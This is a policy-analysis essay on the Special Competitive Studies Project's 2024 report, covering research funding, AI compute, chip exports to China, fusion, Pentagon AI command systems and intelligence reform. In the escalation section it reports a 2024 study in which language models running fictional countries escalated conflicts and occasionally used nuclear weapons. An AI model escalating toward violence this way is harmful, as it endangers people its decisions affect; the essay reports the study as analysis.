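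The administration has also sought promises from companies. When it unveiled a voluntary accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force later met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for standards of internal control and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Outside auditors are a more direct check on the developers of advanced AI than anything in SCSP's report. Their weakness is that the companies hire them and no law enforces the accord.

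### Paying for research

SCSP argues that private investors won't wait long enough for some technologies to pay off and that federal budgets are too small and too slow. Its 2030 target for federal research spending is 1 percent of GDP, compared with 0.73 percent in 2022. At 2023 GDP of $27.36 trillion, those shares equal $273.6 billion and $199.7 billion. The gap of about $74 billion a year is roughly eight times the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF). If GDP grew by 4.5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, the gap between the two shares would be about $100 billion in 2030.

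SCSP says the target of 1 percent of GDP would roughly match the share spent in the 1960s and 1970s, the time of the Apollo programme. But federal research spending peaked at nearly 2 percent of GDP in the mid-1960s, and 1 percent is closer to the level of the late 1970s.

SCSP wants spending on non-defence AI research to double every year and reach $32 billion in 2026. The target comes from NSCAI's 2021 plan, which started at $2 billion in 2022 and doubled four times. SCSP kept the target even though spending had already fallen behind that plan. By the government's count, civilian AI research received only around $3 billion in 2024, and doubling that twice would bring it to $12 billion in 2026.

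Federal research spending has probably fallen below the 0.73 percent of GDP from which SCSP wanted to raise it, because it stayed near $200 billion while GDP passed $30 trillion. For 2026, Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while protecting AI and quantum research. Congress refused most of the cut and gave the agency $8.75 billion.

Private money has been far more plentiful. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), citing the International Energy Agency, reports that five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were likely to invest 75 percent more in 2026. This spending weakens the case for subsidising the largest AI models, but it doesn't replace federal support for basic science or for the National AI Research Resource that SCSP wants to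 fund, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

### Computing power

SCSP expects progress in chips to lag behind demand from AI. It doubts that Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, will last. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year, or at least sixteenfold in two years. If each chip's computing power only doubles in that time, developers have to get the remaining eightfold increase mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer. This is why data centres and their electricity bills have grown so quickly.

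SCSP proposes a moonshot for hybrid computing. A hybrid machine would combine conventional chips with other kinds of hardware, and software would send each problem to the hardware that suits it. SCSP names several candidates for the other hardware. In-memory computing does calculations where the data is stored, which saves the energy of moving it. Reversible computing avoids erasing information, because every erasure gives off heat. Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance at very low temperatures.

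SCSP says new designs could improve performance and energy use a thousandfold or more. That is about ten doublings, or twenty years of Moore's Law at its traditional pace. But the figure is best read as a hope, because SCSP gives no source, date or test for it, and a gain on one kind of calculation may not carry over to a whole AI system. The Genesis Mission is the closest federal effort, but it mainly links existing machines, and the companies have put most of their money into more conventional chips. A hybrid programme might still be worth funding, because companies investing so heavily in present designs may neglect alternatives with a distant payoff.

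### Chips for China

SCSP also wants to deny China advanced chips. It asks for controls on whole sectors or countries, more enforcement staff and better software at the Commerce Department, and a joint system of controls with allies.

American policy on chip exports has since changed direction several times. The Biden administration had required licences for certain advanced chips bound for China since 2022, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. In April it had halted sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the earlier limits, but it allowed them again three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump cleared the more powerful H200 for approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US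 government. The Commerce Department then agreed to consider applications case by case, ABC News reports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

In November 2026 the American government tightened the rules again. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in another country's data centre. The new rule is meant to stop this, according to the official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing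 power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Because Washington fears that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass chips on, exports to those countries also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

This is close to the broad, loophole-closing control that SCSP wanted. But SCSP had hoped for a stronger Commerce Department, and according to the notice, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

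Supporters of chip sales to China say that Chinese companies will be slower to build their own chips if they can buy American ones, and that the revenue pays for American research. Opponents reply that a shortage of computing power is one of the main constraints on Chinese developers. The opponents have the better argument in the short term, since Beijing is building its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia sells there. Their case is harder to judge over ten years, because controls also guarantee Chinese chip-makers a home market. The effect of controls also depends on enforcement. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a debate over whether Washington does enough to keep chips out of China, and days later senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

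### Fusion and the data centres

SCSP's energy moonshot is to have several fusion pilot plants on the grid within a decade, by about 2034. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. The government would expand its existing fusion programmes and support several designs at once, so that one technical failure would not end the whole effort.

SCSP cites the first fusion ignition, in 2022, as proof of American leadership, but that achievement is a long way from a power plant. In the experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lasers delivered about 2 megajoules of energy to a target, which released about 3, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. A power plant must continuously produce more electricity than the entire site uses and withstand the damage that fusion does to its walls.

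SCSP continued its work on fusion by setting up the Commission on the Scaling of Fusion Energy, which Bajraktari chaired with Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and James Risch, a Republican. In October 2025 the commission called for a federal investment of about $10 billion. The 2024 report had not given a figure. The same month, the Energy Department published a plan for commercial fusion in the 2030s, and it then created an office for fusion.

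Some fusion companies have set earlier dates. Helion has promised Microsoft at least 50 megawatts from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia for the early 2030s, and Google is due to take half its output. If either company keeps to its schedule, SCSP's ten-year timeline will look cautious. But fusion companies have missed many dates, and while these contracts show customer interest, they aren't evidence that the machines work.

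Even on those dates, fusion would arrive too late for the present boom in data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. One of the largest new sites can draw a gigawatt, twenty times what Helion has promised Microsoft. Developers have therefore turned to gas turbines, batteries, solar power and old nuclear reactors, including one at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart in 2027 to supply Microsoft. SCSP says that energy needs "a diversified approach", but its report proposes no programme for gas, conventional nuclear power or new transmission lines, which could supply more electricity before 2030.

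## AI in defence and intelligence, and the report's reception in Washington

The Pentagon has moved towards much of what SCSP wanted for the armed forces, usually in its own way. In intelligence, the government mostly moved in the opposite direction and dismantled the existing office that SCSP most wanted to strengthen. There is little sign that "Vision for Competitiveness" caused either result.

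### A new offset

SCSP wants AI and other new technologies to give the United States an "offset" against China, meaning a technological lead that makes up for an enemy's larger forces. American nuclear weapons served this purpose in the 1950s, but the nuclear threat became less believable once Moscow had a comparable arsenal, so the Pentagon turned to stealth and precision weapons. Robert Work, who sits on SCSP's board, had led a "Third Offset" effort a decade earlier as deputy secretary of defense, and it also relied on AI and on combining people with machines.

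The government drove the research behind the earlier offsets and could keep much of it secret. SCSP admits that private companies now lead the government and outspend it in AI, quantum computing, autonomous systems and space. Companies can also refuse the Pentagon's terms. Google left Project Maven, which used AI to search drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

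Commercial technology also spreads quickly. Chinese models are only months behind, so a better model is unlikely to offset China's military advantages for long. American forces would have to be better at using AI and have enough machines for it to control. China has the advantage in machines. In *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a statement on SCSP's behalf, Lin (2025) put the Chinese company DJI's share of the drone market at nearly 70 percent.

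### What SCSP wanted from the Pentagon

SCSP proposes a Joint Futures Command to help the military use new technology faster. Its staff would watch for new technologies, work out how they will change warfare, recommend the design of future forces and buy some equipment that all the services need. The services mostly buy for themselves, so equipment that links them may not be a priority for any of them.

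The United States has tried something similar with Joint Forces Command, which developed and tested new ways of fighting for all the services until the Pentagon closed it in 2011 to save money. SCSP doesn't explain why a new command would last longer, though having its own equipment budget would help. In August 2025 the Pentagon chose a lighter arrangement than a new command. It scrapped its slow process for approving joint requirements, created a board to match urgent military problems with money, and set up an office to run early experiments with companies. Two months later the Army merged its Futures Command, the obvious model for SCSP's proposal, with its training command.

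SCSP also wants AI-assisted command systems that combine reports from satellites, drones and radar, pick out likely targets and suggest how to respond. An officer then decides. The Pentagon was already building such systems. It announced a first working version of its command network in February 2024, and that May it gave the software company Palantir a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System. A year later it raised the contract's limit to almost $1.3 billion. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added a project for AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

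SCSP suggests giving Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks those of enemies, wider powers to coordinate hacking with information operations and electronic warfare, such as jamming. It also mentions two possible sources of skilled staff: an Information Warfare Service and a Digital Service Academy, which NSCAI had proposed in 2021. In November 2025 the Pentagon gave Cyber Command more control over how the services recruit, train and keep its personnel. This addresses the shortage of skilled people but not SCSP's larger question about information and electronic warfare.

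The Army's changes to technical careers closely match SCSP's proposals. SCSP asked for technical career paths in each service, higher pay for outside experts, and part-time service for people who keep their jobs in technology companies. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including senior people from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, part-time lieutenant colonels. That December it created a career field for officers who specialise in AI. The part-time posts bring in rare skills, but they also raise conflict-of-interest questions like those Schmidt has faced, since these companies want military contracts.

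### Self-deterrence and the risk of war

SCSP says the United States should not "self-deter" from preventing or rolling back destabilising acts by its rivals, meaning that it should not give up a useful action for fear of a reaction that might never come. SCSP introduces its defence proposals by quoting the argument in the Rockefeller panels' report that a country gains a decent chance of avoiding war only "by resolutely accepting the risk".

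This advice is more dangerous when combined with faster command systems. When software shortens the time between detecting an attack and answering it, people have less time to discover that the alarm is false. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a satellite warning of incoming American missiles, and correctly decided it was an error. If each side expects the other to act at machine speed, each also has a reason to strike before it loses its own systems.

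Simulations offer some support for this worry. In a wargame published by the research organisation RAND in 2020, players handled a crisis in Asia using forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. All five models showed some escalation, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. RAND's result is more relevant, because those models are long out of date and advising an officer is very different from running a country. Even so, a wargame shows only how escalation could happen and doesn't measure how likely it is.

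Advocates of deterrence reply that wars often begin because an attacker expects a quick and easy victory. Faster American forces make that victory less likely. Software can also give leaders more time to think by doing in seconds the sorting that used to take hours. Caution, too, has drawbacks. For months or years, Washington refused to give Ukraine tanks, fighter jets and longer-range missiles because it feared Russia's reaction. It later approved all three, and Russia did not attack NATO. This suggests that some of the fears were exaggerated, although Russia may have tolerated the weapons partly because they arrived gradually.

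Deterrence is a good reason to build faster systems, but it does not reduce the need to study escalation. A government that has examined how an enemy might react is better able to tell real dangers from imagined ones, which it needs to do to avoid self-deterrence. Some senators evidently want more of this work. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate in May, has a section on research into AI and inadvertent escalation and another on clear labels for AI outputs that help choose targets.

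### Intelligence beyond secrets

SCSP argues that the intelligence agencies still focus too much on secrets. They collect classified information for a small circle of officials and give little help to the companies and universities that foreign governments steal from. SCSP wants the agencies to study economics and technology as closely as they study armies, make more use of public data, and share what they learn more widely.

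The first proposal in "Vision for Competitiveness" is a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, an economic counterpart to the National Counterterrorism Center. Its analysts would follow rivals' investments, companies and supply chains, warn American industry about theft, and look for economic pressure points that Washington could use. The hard part would be deciding which companies get the information. American rules forbid spying to give domestic companies a competitive advantage, and a warning that reaches one chip-maker before another could have that effect. SCSP doesn't say how the center would handle this.

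Congress has since made such a center harder to create. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) repealed the director of national intelligence's power to set up new national intelligence centers and closed the existing center for counterproliferation and biosecurity. But the law also requires some of the analysis that SCSP wanted, including an estimate of China's progress in biotechnology, a list of Chinese organisations that support its military, and a strategy for sharing intelligence on critical technologies. It also creates a post to manage intelligence collection on China. Congress evidently wants more economic and technological intelligence from a smaller central office. The law authorised about $679 million for the unclassified account that helps pay for that office, and the Senate bill for 2027 would cut this to $568 million.

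SCSP also proposes an agency for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or commercially available information. This work is scattered across the CIA, two Pentagon agencies and several civilian ones. The new agency would do nearly all of it in unclassified offices, and a non-profit foundation would help find data and software suppliers. SCSP leaves open whether the agency should belong to the intelligence community. An unclassified agency could hire people without long security checks and share its findings with allies and the public. But analysts often need to compare public data with secret reports, and a separate agency could make that harder. Commercial data can also reveal a great deal about Americans, such as where their phones have been, so an agency buying it in bulk would need strict privacy rules. Neither the December 2025 law nor the Senate bill creates such an agency.

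Under a directive from 2015, an intelligence agency that learns of a threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must try to warn that person. SCSP would extend this duty to warn to the theft of intellectual property, targeted disinformation and cyberattacks. There is a good case for some extension, because a company that knows it is a target can protect itself. But agencies would have to issue far more warnings, and each could expose how an agency learned of the threat. SCSP limits its proposal to "critical" threats but does not define the term. In the 2025 law, Congress kept the duty's narrow scope but required an agency that warns someone in the United States to also tell the FBI, which must keep a record. Congress was mainly concerned about Iranian plots to kill former American officials.

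### The end of the Foreign Malign Influence Center

The Foreign Malign Influence Center opened in 2022 to coordinate the spy agencies' work on foreign influence, especially in elections. SCSP called it "a good start" but wanted it to do more than analyse and coordinate. It proposed that the Center be able to disrupt foreign disinformation campaigns at their source when ordered to, warn the public about them, and help the organisations under attack.

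In August 2025 the administration did the reverse. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut her office's workforce by more than 40 percent, and officials called the center "redundant", Newsday reports. Many of its duties went to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the National Intelligence Council, according to Defense One (2026). Gabbard's office also argued that the center's coordination with social media companies raised constitutional concerns. The December 2025 law closes other offices but not the center, so the decision was the administration's own.

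The claim that the center was redundant is weak. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group that tracks foreign interference and strongly opposed the decision, notes that the administration had already shut related units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. The center was the last federal body dedicated to the subject.

The constitutional concern deserves more attention, because officials who tell a platform about foreign posts may also pressure it to remove lawful speech by Americans. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about such contacts without deciding where the limit lies. This concern is a reason to restrict what officials may ask of companies, but it doesn't apply to most of what SCSP proposed, because officials can warn the public about a Russian campaign without asking anyone to delete posts.

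Some of the work continued in other forms. Defense One reports that two officials took charge of election threats in May 2026. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritize election defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). The military can act against hackers abroad, but it is a poor substitute for an office that talks to local election officials. The following month, sources described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry, just as AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* likewise says the administration scaled back its work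 while Russia, China and Iran kept up secret campaigns.

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, said they had better access under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). They also described Russian disinformation and more narrowly targeted Chinese efforts before the November elections.

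### Who noticed the report

There is no known independent review of "Vision for Competitiveness" in a major newspaper or policy journal, though one may exist. A local newspaper's website ran NewsUSA's *New Report Outlines a Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) in June, but this isn't independent coverage because NewsUSA distributes promotional articles for other publications to reprint.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) was much more visible than the report. Its newsletter promoted its first AI Expo, a conference and trade fair held in Washington on May 7 and 8, 2024. The report must have come out later, because it cites a Senate paper published on May 15. Press coverage of the fair, including a long and hostile article in the *Guardian*, therefore shows interest in SCSP and its exhibitors but doesn't show that anyone read the report.

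The report may have attracted little debate because many of its recommendations are vague. SCSP advises Washington to confront its rivals "with tact and precision", which nobody would oppose. It tells the Pentagon to identify "a set of attributes" for new ways of fighting, and almost any policy would satisfy that.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that soon drew far more attention than "Vision for Competitiveness". He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence soon after. He expected the government to take over its development, and he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. SCSP had already urged Washington to prepare for AGI and warned that rivals would try to build it first, so mainstream security thinking was moving in Aschenbrenner's direction before he published. But he was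 much more specific, with a timetable and a detailed account of how AI would improve. He also treated the control of superhuman AI, which SCSP barely discussed, as an unsolved problem.

SCSP's testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2025 is better evidence of its access to policymakers. Lin used the same six technologies as the 2024 report and judged that China led in batteries, 5G, commercial drones and advanced manufacturing. To explain where China led and what it wanted next, he cited SCSP's reports from 2022 and 2025 but not "Vision for Competitiveness". He also supplied some of the evidence about AGI that the 2024 report lacked by naming two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build it, though this doesn't show that China's leaders have made it a race. The testimony came three months after the commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI,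 so it can't have prompted that recommendation.

### A test of influence

Two of SCSP's proposals are specific enough to trace. A Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House would coordinate technology strategy. An Office of Global Competition Analysis would compare American technology with that of rivals and keep its staff and methods from one administration to the next.

The council and the analysis office had both been proposed before 2024. NSCAI recommended the council in 2021. Senators Michael Bennet, Ben Sasse and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create the analysis office in June 2022, and Bennet, Warner and Todd Young introduced another, the Global Technology Leadership Act, a year later. The first bill failed, and the second died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Trump's AI task force of October 2026 does some of the coordinating that SCSP wanted the council to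 do, but only for AI.

The report could not have been the origin of the 2023 bill, even if Congress had passed the bill after May 2024. It might have won the bill a few votes, but showing that would require a sponsor who cited the report or a staff member who recalled using it. The same caution applies to the Pentagon's command systems, which the Pentagon was already building before SCSP recommended them. SCSP, senators and defence officials often draw on the same earlier work and respond to the same events, so they can reach the same policy independently.

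On May 15, four senators published an AI roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI spending, the same amount SCSP called for. Both had taken the figure from NSCAI, so the match does not show that SCSP influenced the senators. SCSP then cited the roadmap as agreeing with its own priorities. Schmidt and Bajraktari may well have influenced the senators, but through NSCAI, the commission they had led three years earlier.
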